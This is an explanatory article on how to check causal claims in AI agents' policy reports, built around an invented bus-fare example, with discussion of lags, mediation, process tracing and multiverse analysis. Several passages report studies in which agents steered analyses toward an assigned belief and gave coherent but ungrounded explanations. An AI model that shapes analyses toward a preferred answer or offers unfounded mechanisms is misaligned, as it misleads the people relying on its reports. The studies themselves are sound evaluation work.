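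Anticipation can hide part of a real effect. If the announcement had already raised employment by 0.5 points in the baseline month, a true effect of 2 points at month twelve would appear as 1.5. Months before the announcement would appear as −0.5, even though nothing unusual had happened in them. *Making Event Study Plots Honest* (Fang and Liebl, 2025) derives this bias and proposes replacing the chart's zero line with a band wide enough to allow for it. A simpler precaution is to repeat the analysis with a baseline from before the announcement.

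Some early effects are artifacts of the method or the data. *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2018) simulated places that adopted a policy at different times, with effects that were zero before adoption and grew afterwards. The conventional regression still usually gave a negative estimate for the period just before adoption, because it mixed in the later effects. Repeated surveys can cause a similar problem if people's answers change as they get used to being interviewed. *Panel Conditioning in Fixed-Effects Models* (2026) proves that this can create a false early trend when the event always falls at the same point in people's time in the survey. So an early effect is a reason to check the code and the data as well as the city's history.

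### Why coming first is not enough

When the timing looks right, an agent may treat the order of events as proof of causation. A common statistical version of this reasoning is *Granger causality*, named after the economist Clive Granger. One series "Granger-causes" a second if the past values of both predict the second better than its own past values alone. Despite its name, this is a test of prediction rather than causation.

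Suppose people buy monthly bus passes as soon as they accept a job and start work a few weeks later. Pass sales would help predict employment, but giving passes away wouldn't necessarily create jobs. A fare cut could also predict employment without causing it, if the council cut fares because it expected a boom and could soon afford to. The test can also miss a real cause. If the council cut fares just enough to offset an expected loss of jobs, employment would stay flat and the fare cut would appear to do nothing.

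The test also requires a choice of how many past months, or lags, to include. Researchers often leave this to an *information criterion*, a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for complexity. *Lag length selection and p-hacking in Granger causality testing*, by Bruns and Stern, found in simulations that these criteria tend to include too many lags when data are limited, and that the resulting models tend to produce false positives. An agent that applies such a criterion to a few years of monthly figures can therefore reach a false finding without deliberately searching for one.

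### How a delay makes an effect look small

Suppose the fare cut has no effect for three months, after which employment rises steadily to 2 points by the end of month twelve. The average effect over the year is the area under that line divided by twelve months:

½ × 9 months × 2 points / 12 months = 0.75 points.

One agent could report 2 points and another 0.75, and both would be right. The plan's verdict rule requires at least 1 point, so the first figure could pass but the second would fail.

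| Period measured (invented effect) | Correct estimate |
|---|---|
| Average over the first six months | 0.17 points |
| Average over the first year | 0.75 points |
| End of month twelve | 2 points |
| Average over two years, if the effect then stays at 2 | 1.4 points |

A council that reviewed a slow-acting policy after six months might cancel it as a failure. When two reports disagree about such a policy, the checker should compare the periods they cover before looking for a mistake in either.

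Delay also affects the estimated lag. Many reports date the start of an effect to the first month in which it is statistically significant, but that month depends on the amount of noise. If each monthly estimate has a standard error of 0.2 points, the steady rise above should become significant around month five. With a standard error of 0.8, it should become significant around month ten, even though the effect starts at the same time. The invented agent's claim that the gap "first appeared in month three" may accurately describe its chart, but with a standard error of 0.8 the chart can't date the start that precisely.

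### Sixty years of studying interest rates

Central banks need to know how long a rise in interest rates takes to affect the economy. *The Short Lags of Monetary Policy* (Buda, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) opens with Milton Friedman's 1961 statement that monetary policy works "only after a lag that is both long and variable". Jerome Powell was still talking about "long and variable lags" as chair of the Federal Reserve in 2023.

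Havranek and Rusnak (2013) collected 67 studies and found that prices reached their lowest point an average of 29 months after a rate rise. The lag was 25 to 50 months in developed economies and 10 to 20 in post-transition ones. *Interest rate hikes are less powerful in reducing inflation than conventional wisdom suggests*, a later review of 409 studies by Enzinger, Gechert and colleagues, puts the low point for prices at four to five years and for output at about two. *Robust Impulse Responses using External Instruments* (2023), an American study, finds the largest effect on real activity just before the end of the first year.

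Bobasu, Ciccarelli and colleagues (2025) note in *Empirical benchmarks for ESCB models* that studies disagree about how strong the effects are, how long they take and even whether they are positive or negative at first. The average 95% intervals for output and prices include zero.

Buda and colleagues used daily records from Spain, including tens of millions of bank transactions. Business sales, which they used to measure output, fell significantly within a week of an unexpected rate rise. Employment barely moved at first, and its largest fall in the first year came on day 365. The analysis stopped there, so the true low point may have been later. When the researchers combined the daily data into quarters, sales seemed not to react until the second quarter, but monthly data still showed the early response.

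Part of the disagreement is about what "lag" means. Sales can begin to fall after one week even if prices take several years to reach their lowest point. The countries and periods also differ, so some of the variation may be real.

But expectations seem to have shaped the published evidence too. Enzinger and colleagues estimate that a finding that output fell significantly two years after a rate rise was about 35 times as likely to be reported as a finding that it grew significantly. The bias was small for immediate effects and strongest at the delays where theory predicts a large effect. Correcting for it reduced the estimated effects by at least half. An agent that takes its predicted lag from the literature may inherit this bias.

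### Explaining market moves from the news

Reports that explain yesterday's market move with yesterday's news give the reader very little to test, because there is only one move, it has many possible causes, and the writer already knows which way the price went.

In *Building Social World Models with Large Language Models*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used language models to identify which news might have moved prices in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract's price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. The researchers wanted to train a forecasting system but had no record of which news had caused which price change. So they gave a model each price change along with articles from the preceding days, and had it score each article as a possible cause.

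The instructions were sensible. They told the model to check whether the news fitted the direction of the move, whether the price would have moved anyway, and whether there was a plausible mechanism. They also warned that most articles deserved a low score.

In one case, the probability that the Bank of Japan would raise interest rates by a stated amount rose from 69.0% to 84.4%. An article published before the probability rose said the bank would consider the pros and cons of raising rates, and the model gave this article a score of 0.95. The attribution is plausible because the article contained relevant news and fitted the direction of the change, but other information could have reached traders at the same time.

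In another case, the probability that the cryptocurrency Ethereum would reach $6,000 by the end of 2026 fell from 32.0% to 22.5% and later recovered. The model gave 0.75 to an article reporting that Ethereum was trading flat. It often named the same article as the cause of moves in other Ethereum contracts, whether up or down. The article was on the right subject and appeared at the right time, but it did not explain any of these moves.

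A large model attributed 11.9% of the moves to news, while a smaller one attributed 47.8%. Yu and colleagues say that these attributions do not prove that news caused the moves, and that some moves probably come from trading itself. On Polymarket, 42% of large moves reversed, compared with 17% on Kalshi, a rival market.

Selecting cases in hindsight can make an explanation look more predictive than it is. On Kalshi, the forecasting system correctly predicted the direction of 84.5% of moves for which the large model had already found a news cause, but only 58.9% of all moves. News-driven moves may be easier to predict, but nobody knows in advance which moves those will be.

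A checker can test such an explanation by giving the article to someone who hasn't seen the price and asking which way it should move. The checker can also search the agent's other reports to see whether it has used the same article to explain a move in the opposite direction. Both checks also work for policy reports that attribute a jump in a monthly figure to whatever happened just before it.

### What the report must state about timing

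The report should give enough detail for a reader to tell a predicted lag from a chosen one, and a delayed effect from a small one. For the bus-fare study, assuming the gradual rise described above, the entries might be:

| Item | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| Dates | The council announced the cut on 1 November and introduced it on 1 January. Employment figures are monthly |
| Meaning of "lag" | Time from the cut until the gap between the cities began to widen |
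| Choice of lag | The plan predicted two to six months. The agent examined twelve months and charted them all |
| Size over time | About 2 points at the end of month twelve, and 0.75 points on average over the year |
| Precision | The gap first appeared in month three, but monthly estimates are too noisy to show exactly when the effect began |
| Before the cut | The chart covers the previous two years. A baseline from before the announcement gives 2.1 points |
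| Still unknown | Employment was still rising when the data ended, so the peak and duration of the effect are unknown |

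## Testing the mechanism itself

Even a perfect randomised trial confirming that the fare cut raised employment by 2 points would not test the agent's explanation that it did so by widening the job search. Residents might have gained the same 2 points through childcare or bus-driving jobs. To test the mechanism, the checker needs data on where people looked for work and what happened when they looked further away.

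An agent's report can present one mechanism as settled when the data fit several. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) calls this *narrative collapse*, but doesn't estimate how often current systems do it. If two mechanisms fit the same data but imply different answers, no method that uses only those data can always give the right answer, however capable the model. A checker can ask the agent to list every mechanism that fits its results and, for each pair, to name an observation that would distinguish them.

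### Dividing the effect between routes

*Mediation analysis* separates the part of an effect that runs through a mediator from the rest. The *indirect effect* is how much employment would change if people's search areas grew as much as cheap fares make them grow, but nothing else about the policy changed. The *direct effect* covers all other routes, including the childcare and the driving jobs.

The usual method fits two regressions:

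search distance = a + b × fare cut + error

employment = c + d × fare cut + g × search distance + error.

The indirect effect is b × g, known as the product of coefficients, and the direct effect is d. Suppose the invented agent finds that the fare cut widened the search area by 3 km, and that each extra kilometre adds 0.4 points to employment. The wider search then accounts for 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 of the 2.0 points, and the other 0.8 comes from the fare cut in other ways.

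The 0.4 is the weak part of this calculation because nobody assigned residents to search near or far. People who badly want a job probably search further and also try harder in interviews. If 0.3 of the 0.4 reflects their motivation, each kilometre adds only 0.1 points, and only 0.3 of the 2.0 points come from searching further. The total effect is still 2.0, so the headline result would not reveal the error.

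Imai, Keele and Yamamoto (2010), in *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects*, set out two assumptions that causal mediation analysis needs. First, among people with the same values of the controls, who gets the policy must be as good as random. Second, among people with the same policy status and the same values of the controls, the mediator must be as good as random. All the controls must be measured before the policy begins. Researchers can't test the second assumption directly, even in a randomised experiment, because the experiment randomises only the policy.

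In their example, 136 students each watched a news report that treated a Ku Klux Klan rally as either a matter of free speech or a threat to public order. Students who saw the public-order version cared more about public order and were less tolerant of the Klan, although the difference in tolerance could have been due to chance. The experimenters randomised the news but not the students' attitudes, so the results don't establish that concern about order reduced tolerance. Conservative students, for example, may have been both more worried about order and more sympathetic to the Klan.

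Adding controls doesn't always help. If parents spend the money they save on fares on childcare, they can look for work further away and also accept more of the jobs they find. Childcare then confounds the relationship between search and employment, but it isn't a pre-policy control because the fare cut caused it. Imai and colleagues explain that these two routes to employment can't then be separated without a further assumption.

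The split between direct and indirect effects can also have two correct answers. A job 10 km away is worth more to someone who can afford the daily journey, so each extra kilometre of search might add 0.2 points under the old fares and 0.4 under the new ones. The indirect effect is then 0.6 or 1.2 points, depending on which fares the calculation holds fixed. An agent that reports only one figure should say which fares it held fixed.

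Imai and colleagues consider sensitivity analysis essential for mediation, and a rough version takes one line of arithmetic. If the agent says the gain came "mostly" through wider search, wider search must account for at least 1 of the 2 points, so each kilometre must add at least 0.33 points. The estimate is 0.4 points per kilometre, so the claim fails if motivation accounts for as little as 0.07 of that.

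### Whether the mediator moved

Many researchers avoid these assumptions by checking only whether the policy changed the mediator. Blackwell, Ma and Opacic (2024), in *Assumption Smuggling in Intermediate Outcome Tests of Causal Mechanisms*, reviewed 487 empirical papers from three leading political science journals. Of the 161 that tested a mechanism quantitatively, about 40% used this check and 10% used formal mediation analysis.

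Blackwell and colleagues prove that this check alone can neither establish a mechanism nor rule one out. Suppose 200 of 1,000 residents start looking for work further away and none of them finds any, while the bus company hires 20 of the other residents as drivers. The average search distance rises and employment rises by 2 percentage points, although nobody got a job by searching further away.

It's also possible to reject a mechanism that works for some people because the average doesn't change. Cheap fares might lead 100 people to search further and 100 others to search closer to home, perhaps because their partners now commute and they have to collect the children. The average distance could stay the same even if many of those who searched further found jobs by doing so.

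Ruling out a mechanism this way requires assuming that the policy moves the mediator in only one direction. Under that assumption, a mediator that doesn't move rules the mechanism out, and a small movement limits how much the mechanism can explain. For example, if the fare cut raises the share of residents who look beyond 5 km by 1 percentage point, at most 1 of the 2 points can have come from people who started looking beyond 5 km.

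The bus-fare plan's test looks for growth in the average distance to the jobs people apply for, so it is fair only if cheap fares don't narrow anyone's search. Before the agent declares the mechanism refuted, it should look for groups whose search narrowed, such as parents of young children. If the average distance does grow, the mechanism has passed this test, but the agent still has to show that the wider search led to jobs.

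### Whether the effect appears where it should

If cheap fares work by widening the job search, they should help people more when few jobs are within walking distance. Comparisons like this are even more common. *Heterogeneous Treatment Effects and Causal Mechanisms* (Fu and Slough, 2024) found that 125 of 222 quantitative articles in three political science journals compared effects across groups, and that 82% of those 125 treated the comparison as evidence about a mechanism.

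Fu and Slough show that such a difference supports the mechanism only if the characteristic that separates the groups doesn't alter the policy's effect in any other way. Distance from jobs probably fails this condition. People who live far from jobs ride the bus more and so save more money, which means we would expect them to gain more under the childcare explanation too. A better comparison would use two neighbourhoods with similar incomes and bus use, only one of which has a direct route to an area with many vacancies.

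Yes-or-no outcomes such as employment cause a further problem. Imagine that employers hire anyone who scores at least 50 on an employability scale, and that saving on fares lets everyone buy interview clothes, which adds 2 points to their score. The policy will then help many people find work in a neighbourhood where a lot of residents score 48 or 49, but few elsewhere. The agent would see a large difference between neighbourhoods even though the policy raised every score equally and job search played no part. It would do better to compare something closer to the mechanism, such as how many interviews people had in distant districts.

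Finding no difference between groups doesn't rule out a mechanism either. Fu and Slough discuss an American study which found that voters know more about state politics when more of their local media market lies in their own state. Its author rejected political advertising as the explanation because the effect was no larger in election season. But advertising might have worked equally well all year, or the season might have been a poor measure of people's exposure to it.

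### Whether the mechanism explains everything

*Testing Mechanisms* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) offers a test that doesn't require the mediator to be as good as randomly assigned. It checks whether the proposed mechanism could account for the *whole* effect. If the mechanism does, outcomes should not change for people whose mediator didn't change.

Nobody knows which people those are, but counting can sometimes settle whether wider search is the only route to new jobs. Suppose cheap fares never narrow anyone's search, and they raise the number of residents who search widely from 300 to 400 in every 1,000. If wider search is the only route, the number who search locally and have a job can't rise, because cheap fares only move people out of the local group. If that number rises from 350 to 365, at least 15 people got their jobs by another route. They are 2.5% of the 600 who search locally under either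 fare.

Kwon and Roth applied the test to an experiment in Saudi Arabia, where most men underestimate how many other men accept women working outside the home. Researchers told some men the truth, then offered all the men a choice between a gift card and a job-search service for their wives. More of the informed men chose the service, and their wives applied for more jobs over the next five months. The test rejected the explanation that the information worked only by getting more men to choose the service. Among women whose husbands wouldn't have signed them up with or without the information, at least 11% applied for jobs because of it. Telling men the truth would therefore probably have some effect even without a job-search service.

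In another experiment, therapy for new mothers improved their finances. The original researchers suggested that it did so by bringing grandmothers into the home and improving relationships with husbands. Kwon and Roth's test rejected each explanation on its own but did not reject the two combined. These rejections are a little less secure than they look because the experiment randomised only 40 areas. In simulations with that many areas, the recommended test wrongly rejected a true grandmother-only explanation about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

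This test can show that an explanation is incomplete, but not that it is right. It also works with a form of difference-in-differences, though the assumption must then cover the whole distribution of search and employment, not just average trends. For the bus-fare report, a rejection would mean changing "because cheaper travel widened the area in which people looked for work" to "partly for reasons other than a wider job search".

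### Weighing single pieces of evidence

Some of the best evidence about a mechanism comes from sources other than statistical estimates, such as a council minute, an employer's hiring record or a bus journey. Political scientists call following such evidence through a single case *process tracing*. A checker can use Bayes' rule to work out how much each piece of evidence should change their mind.

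Suppose that the checker starts by giving the job-search mechanism a 0.3 chance of being real. The agent then finds that people applied for jobs further away after the fare cut. This would happen 95% of the time if the mechanism were real, but also 60% of the time if it weren't, since a growing economy creates distant vacancies too. The new probability is

0.3 × 0.95 / (0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.60) = 0.40.

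Suppose instead that travel-card records show newly hired residents making their first trips to their employers' districts just after the fare cut, and that the same people had earlier turned down interviews there because of the fare. Evidence this detailed would rarely exist even if the mechanism were real, but it would be very surprising if the mechanism were not real.

| Evidence (invented) | Chance of finding it if the mechanism is real | Chance if it is not | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
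|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for more distant jobs | 95% | 60% | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Travel cards and refused interviews | 30% | 2% | 0.87 | 0.23 |

Political scientists call the search for more distant applications a *hoop test*, because a mechanism must pass it to remain plausible but gains little support from passing. The travel-card record is a *smoking gun*, because finding it would strongly support the mechanism, while not finding it would only slightly weaken the case. Agents' reports are likely to contain many passed hoop tests, since these are easy to find and seem to support the mechanism.

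The percentages are judgements, so an agent that sets them after seeing the evidence can reach nearly any answer. The commissioner should put them in the plan, with a separate figure for each rival mechanism. The agent must also avoid counting the same evidence twice. Five independent pieces of evidence, each as weak as the distant applications, would together raise the probability from 0.3 to 0.81, but five newspaper articles that repeat one press release should count as a single piece.

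A program can do the arithmetic separately from the agent. In *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, Roy and Parbhoo (2026) have a language model propose several causal diagrams and then answer yes-or-no questions about what would change if someone altered one variable. An outside program uses the answers to update the probability of each diagram. The method can find the right diagram only if the model proposed it. The questions in their tests supplied the facts, so a model's answers about a real city wouldn't replace evidence from that city.

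### Checking causal statements against each other

An agent's causal statements may conflict even if each one sounds reasonable. Jahn and Janzing (2026), in *Evaluating Bivariate Causal Statements Based on Mutual Compatibility*, propose a test for such conflicts that needs no experiment. The agent must state an effect for every pair of variables in a set, and the checker needs data on how the variables are correlated.

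Suppose an agent has data from many cities on how cheap the buses are, how far people search for work, and employment. Each pair of variables has a correlation of 0.5, and the agent attributes every correlation entirely to cause and effect. It says that, on a standardised scale, cheap fares affect search by 0.5, search affects employment by 0.5, and the total effect of cheap fares on employment is 0.5.

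Each statement fits its own pair of variables perfectly, but together they imply a higher correlation between search and employment than the data show. Of the total effect of fares on employment, 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 runs through search, which leaves 0.25 for other routes. Because fares affect search and also affect employment through those other routes, they create a correlation of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 between the two. Adding the claimed effect of search on employment, 0.5, gives 0.625, but the observed correlation is 0.5. The agent's statements can all be true only if some hidden factor happens to cancel the extra 0.125.

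Jahn and Janzing consider such cancellations implausible. For each pair of variables, they square the part of the covariance that the separate statements leave unexplained. Their compatibility score is the sum of these squares minus the same sum for the combined model. In this example, the score is 0 − 0.125², or about −0.016. A negative score is evidence against the list of statements. If the agent lowered the effect of search on employment to 0.33, the conflict would disappear and the score would be positive.

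A positive score doesn't show that the statements are true. All three correlations in the example are equal, so the agent would get the same score if it reversed every arrow and claimed that employment widens people's search and wider search makes fares cheap. Jahn and Janzing therefore treat positive scores as inconclusive.

They also tested several language models on seven variables from Gapminder, a collection of country statistics, including income, literacy and life expectancy. More capable models tended to score higher, but many models had negative scores, which is worse than the positive score of randomly generated effects. Passing this test is therefore only a minimal requirement for a model.

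In another version of the test, the models stated only whether each effect or confounder existed. Their lists had to follow simple consistency rules. For example, a list that includes an effect of fares on search and an effect of search on employment must also include an effect of fares on employment. Only one list broke no rules, and it included an effect between every pair of variables. A checker should therefore be wary of an agent that achieves consistency by linking every pair of variables.

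### How well agents design experiments

A city that can run an experiment can test the mechanism much more directly. It could randomly divide low-income residents into three groups. The first would get a free pass for the whole network, the second would get a pass valid only near home plus enough cash to make the two offers equally valuable, and the third would get nothing. If people find work because they can search further, only the full pass should help much, but if they find work because they have more money, both offers should help.

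Designing such comparisons seems to be harder for agents than interpreting them. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 models a simulated system and a limited budget for observations and experiments. The models had to find which variables *directly* affected an outcome, and the variables had meaningless names so that general knowledge wouldn't help. In tasks with linear effects, 94.4% of the errors that the researchers could trace came from how the models designed the experiments, and the rest came from how they interpreted the results.

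To find a direct effect, the agent has to change one variable while holding the others fixed. Failure to hold the others fixed accounted for 44% of traced errors in systems with mediators and 1% in systems without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right causes in 14 of 15 systems when the researchers supplied properly controlled experiments, but in only 9 with uncontrolled experiments.

Giving one agent 125 times the budget raised its success rate from 17% to 78%, mostly because it tested more variables, but it still rarely held the other variables fixed while testing one. Three models that had never run a controlled experiment unprompted averaged between 2.7 and 4.5 per task when given a written five-step procedure, and they solved 87%, 73% and 40% of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved every task without the procedure. Anyone commissioning work from another model should specify the required comparison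 in the request.

Agents sometimes gave correct answers without running good experiments. The two weakest models gathered adequate evidence on only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, yet named exactly the right set of causes in 13% and 33% of tasks. A checker who looked only at the answers would have given the agents too much credit.

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on something closer to a policy problem. An agent learns that output has fallen in a system such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward. It has 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls to change, and must then recommend a fix and explain the cause. The table shows results from each model's first run.

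| Model | Recommended a fix that worked | Also explained the cause correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | 41% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50% | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 33% | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30% | 13% |
| Average of all 12 models | 20% | 11% |

Across all the models, only 55% of the fixes that worked came with a correct explanation.

No model solved more than 6% of the cases where two independent causes each explained part of the loss, or more than 6% of those where a treatment helped one group and harmed another. These failures are worrying because policies often have several mechanisms and affect people differently. The test does exaggerate the difficulty in one respect, because Chen and colleagues assigned the causes at random, which made general knowledge useless. An agent studying bus fares could use general knowledge to recognize that some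 explanations are unlikely, such as people turning down jobs because the bus is too cheap.

Agents can do better when they see a full record of their work. GPT-6 Astra fully solved 41% of the problems in the normal setup, where it saw only its own notes and its latest result, and 56% when it saw the whole history. GPT-6.1 Sol didn't improve with the full history, but its results varied so much that three ordinary runs on the same problems gave 43%, 22% and 31%. One successful run is therefore weak evidence that an agent's explanations are reliable.

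### Plausible explanations without grounding

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* reports experiments in which models chose settings for a task and explained their choices. An explanation counted as grounded if the mechanism it described matched the changes the researcher measured. When models tuned a compiler, which translates source code into processor instructions, much of what determined the speed was hidden from them. Their choices succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were grounded. When they tuned the training of another model, they could see more of what was happening, and their explanations were grounded 30 points more often than their choices succeeded.

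The explanations were coherent in both settings, so a reader couldn't have used coherence to tell the good ones from the bad. With only two tasks, the experiments can't show that visibility caused the reversal. But a city's job market is surely closer to the hidden kind, since an agent sees monthly totals and not why people took jobs.

Asking for reasons can also change the answer. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, three models answered housing questions either with a choice alone or with a short explanation followed by a choice. Depending on the model, 20.6% to 35.3% of answers differed between the two formats. Some would have differed anyway, because the models' outputs are partly random. But an explanation written before the choice may influence it, so a checker shouldn't treat the explanation as an account of how the model would have answered without being asked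 for reasons.

*LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (Wang, 2026) distinguishes between predicting what people will choose, giving a plausible reason for the choice, and explaining it. Accurate predictions and well-written reasons are evidence only of the first two. To count as an explanation, an account has to name its target, such as a preference or a constraint, and pass a test that a system good only at inventing reasons would fail. The researcher also has to limit the claim to the people and tasks tested. The paper is about models of human decisions, so its requirements are relevant to the bus-fare mechanism, which is also about human decisions.

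A checker can try this with little effort. The checker gives a second model the bus-fare result without the data and asks it to explain the result, then tells another copy that employment *fell* by 2 points and asks it to explain that. If both explanations are as convincing as the agent's, the agent's explanation is no reason to believe its mechanism. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a whole field: once false claims look as convincing as true ones, the share of published findings that are true is no higher than the share of researchers' initial ideas that were true.

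The paragraph can still be useful, because a model may suggest a mechanism that nobody had considered, and Wang gives credit for that. The mechanism should go into the report as a hypothesis, with the test that could refute it.

### Whether to require a mechanism before acting

The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson argued in 2007 that establishing a causal claim in the health sciences normally takes evidence both that the cause makes a difference to the outcome and that a mechanism connects them. Statistical evidence that the cause makes a difference may reflect a confounder, which knowledge of the mechanism can help rule out. A real mechanism may also have little overall effect because another one works against it, and only statistical evidence can show that.

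Critics reply that requiring a mechanism can delay action that would save lives. In 1847, Ignaz Semmelweis had doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths from fever fell sharply. The germ theory of disease came later, so he had no mechanism his colleagues accepted, and many rejected his advice. Defenders of Russo and Williamson can answer that the thesis concerns when a claim is *established*, and that people may reasonably act before then.

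Critics such as Jeremy Howick also point out that convincing mechanisms have often misled doctors. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are a warning sign of sudden death, so doctors gave patients drugs to suppress them. The drugs did suppress this mediator, but a large American trial around 1990 found that patients given either of two such drugs died more often than patients given a placebo. This is a strong argument against relying on a mechanism alone, but Russo and Williamson don't recommend that. It is a weaker argument against asking for both kinds of evidence.

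It seems wrong to require evidence about the mechanism for every policy decision, or for none. If a randomised trial in the city had found the 2-point effect, the council could reasonably keep its cheap fares without knowing why they worked. Evidence about the mechanism is much more useful when the agent has compared only two cities, because a new warehouse or a regional boom would be unlikely to produce travel-card records like those above. The mechanism also matters whenever the council plans something different from what the agent studied, such as taking the policy to a new place or limiting the cheap fares to off-peak hours. Cheap off-peak fares would save passengers some money but wouldn't help anyone reach a job that starts at eight in the morning. The council would therefore need to know whether the 2 points came from the savings or from the longer journeys to work.

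## Measuring how far the answer depends on analytic choices

The invented 2-point estimate comes from a single specification, with one comparison city, one income line, one set of controls and one statistical model. Another competent analyst could have chosen differently at each step. The 95% interval of 0.4 to 3.6 covers only chance variation in the data, so it leaves out the uncertainty from these choices.

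### Seventy-three teams with the same data

In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues (2022) gave 73 research teams the same international survey data and asked whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Everyone who finished became a co-author whatever they found, so nobody needed a striking result. The teams also submitted their plans before running their models.

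The teams produced 1,253 estimates. About a quarter were significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts, 17% were significantly positive, and the rest didn't differ significantly from zero. Some teams drew two conclusions, for a total of 89. Teams concluded 23 times that the hypothesis was supported, 54 times that it should be rejected, and 12 times that it couldn't be tested with the data.

Breznau and colleagues tried to explain the differences using 107 analytic decisions and the researchers' expertise and beliefs, but more than 95% of the variation in the estimates remained unexplained. A government that had commissioned only one of these teams would have received a definite answer, with little sign of how much another team's answer might differ.

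### Multiverse analysis and specification curves

A *multiverse analysis* runs every reasonable combination of choices instead of one. Suppose the bus-fare study could use any of 4 comparison cities, 3 income lines, 2 measures of employment, 5 sets of controls and 3 baseline periods, which gives 360 combinations, or specifications. A *specification curve* charts their estimates from lowest to highest, with a grid underneath that marks the choices behind each one. If nearly all the high estimates use the same comparison city, the checker knows which choice to question.

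One analyst usually writes the list of choices for this method, so it leaves out any that the analyst didn't think of. Seventy-three teams will think of more, but few commissioners can recruit that many.

A similar exercise takes little effort with agents. The commissioner gives many agents the same data and question, keeps them from seeing each other's work, and has them log every specification they try, including the ones they discard. A separate reviewer removes specifications with serious errors. The checker then compares the reported result with the results from the remaining specifications to see where it falls among them.

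### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, tested how much an agent's starting belief affects its results. They chose four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, how social media affects teenagers' mental health, and how the balance between two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. For each question, 20 agents received a short paragraph stating one belief and 20 received a paragraph stating the opposite. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and were told to analyse the data rigorously.

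Each agent ran ten rounds of ten models, using the results so far to decide what to try next. It then chose one of its 100 models as its finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

On all four questions, agents with opposing beliefs reported different results. On the immigration question, the agents estimated how much welfare support changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. The two sides' average estimates differed by 2.0 percentage points, which is 72% of the 2.8-point gap between human teams with opposing views. When the researchers shuffled the immigration figures between countries and years to remove any real relationship, the agents' estimates still differed by 0.8 points, a gap that can only have come from their analytic choices.

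The human benchmark is less certain than the gap between the agents. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, reanalysed the 73-team study and found that pro-immigration teams reported more positive effects. The difference was small until they controlled for the teams' academic disciplines. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Finding*, reply that the result depends on a coding error that effectively excluded 80 estimates. According to the blog post *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*, 81 of their 84 alternative models show no significant effect of ideology. Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, deny that there was a coding error and stand by their conclusions. This dispute doesn't affect the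 agents' gap, because Miao and colleagues assigned the agents' beliefs and kept everything else the same.

The instructions put more pressure on the agents than a passing remark from a commissioner would. They told the agents to approach the analysis from their assigned perspective and reminded them of it in every round.

### Why reviewers passed most of the analyses

A different model, GPT-5.4, reviewed a summary of each agent's final analysis and found no major error in 137 of 160 (86%). The results above include only those 137. Reviewers with PhD-level statistical training also judged 40 of the analyses, three per analysis, and at least two of the three passed 31 (78%). GPT-5.4's pass rates were similar for both sides of each question, so the disagreement didn't come from one side doing worse work.

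A pass meant only that a competent researcher could defend the analysis. The reviewers saw a summary and not the code, and they had instructions not to fail an analysis for limitations that any study of the same data would share. An unmeasured confounder that affected every analysis would therefore not have counted against any of them.

The AI reviewer may also have been poor at telling good analyses from bad. It agreed with the majority of experts on 28 of the 40 analyses, but a reviewer that passed every analysis would have agreed with them on 31.

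The logs show how acceptable analyses led to opposite answers. In the first round, the two sides' average results were nearly identical. The gap widened as the agents chose new models based on earlier ones, which Miao and colleagues call *exploration*. It widened again at *selection*, when each agent picked its final result.

For example, two agents ran similar simple regressions and got small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent took its estimate as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare. The pro-immigration agent attributed its estimate to differences between countries and decided to adjust for them. Either response would look reasonable in a finished report.

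The pro-immigration agents also had about twice the odds of measuring immigration by recent flows rather than by how many immigrants live in a country. Analyses of flows tended to give positive results, while analyses of the number of immigrants tended to give negative ones. A checker who reads only one agent's log can see which of its 100 results the agent selected, but not what an agent with another belief would have explored.

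### The m-value

Miao and colleagues propose a measure of how unusual a reported result is among acceptable analyses of the same data. If *t* is the reported result and *T* is the result of an acceptable analysis drawn at random, then

m = 2 × the smaller of P(*T* ≤ *t*) and P(*T* ≥ *t*).

The *Agentic Bootstrap* estimates m from analyses supplied by agents. Suppose 1,000 bus-fare analyses pass review and 15 of them give an effect of 2 points or more. The share is 0.015, so m = 2 × 0.015 = 0.03. The doubling follows the convention for two-sided p-values, which count unusually low results as well as high ones.

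| | p-value | m-value |
|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | The analysis | The data |
| What varies | The data that chance might have produced | The analysis that someone might have chosen |
| What a small value means | Data like these would be unusual if there were no effect | The result is unusual among acceptable analyses |
| Bus-fare study (invented) | 0.012 | 0.03 |

If the analysis is right, the small p-value is evidence that the fare cut had an effect. But nearly all the other acceptable analyses found a smaller effect, as the small m-value shows.

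An agent can get an m-value of 0.03 without having picked a favourable result. If it chose one of the 1,000 analyses at random, it would get an m-value below 0.05 about one time in twenty. And if the commissioner fixed the specification before anyone saw the results, nobody can have chosen it for its result. The council would still learn that the 2 points depend on unusual choices.

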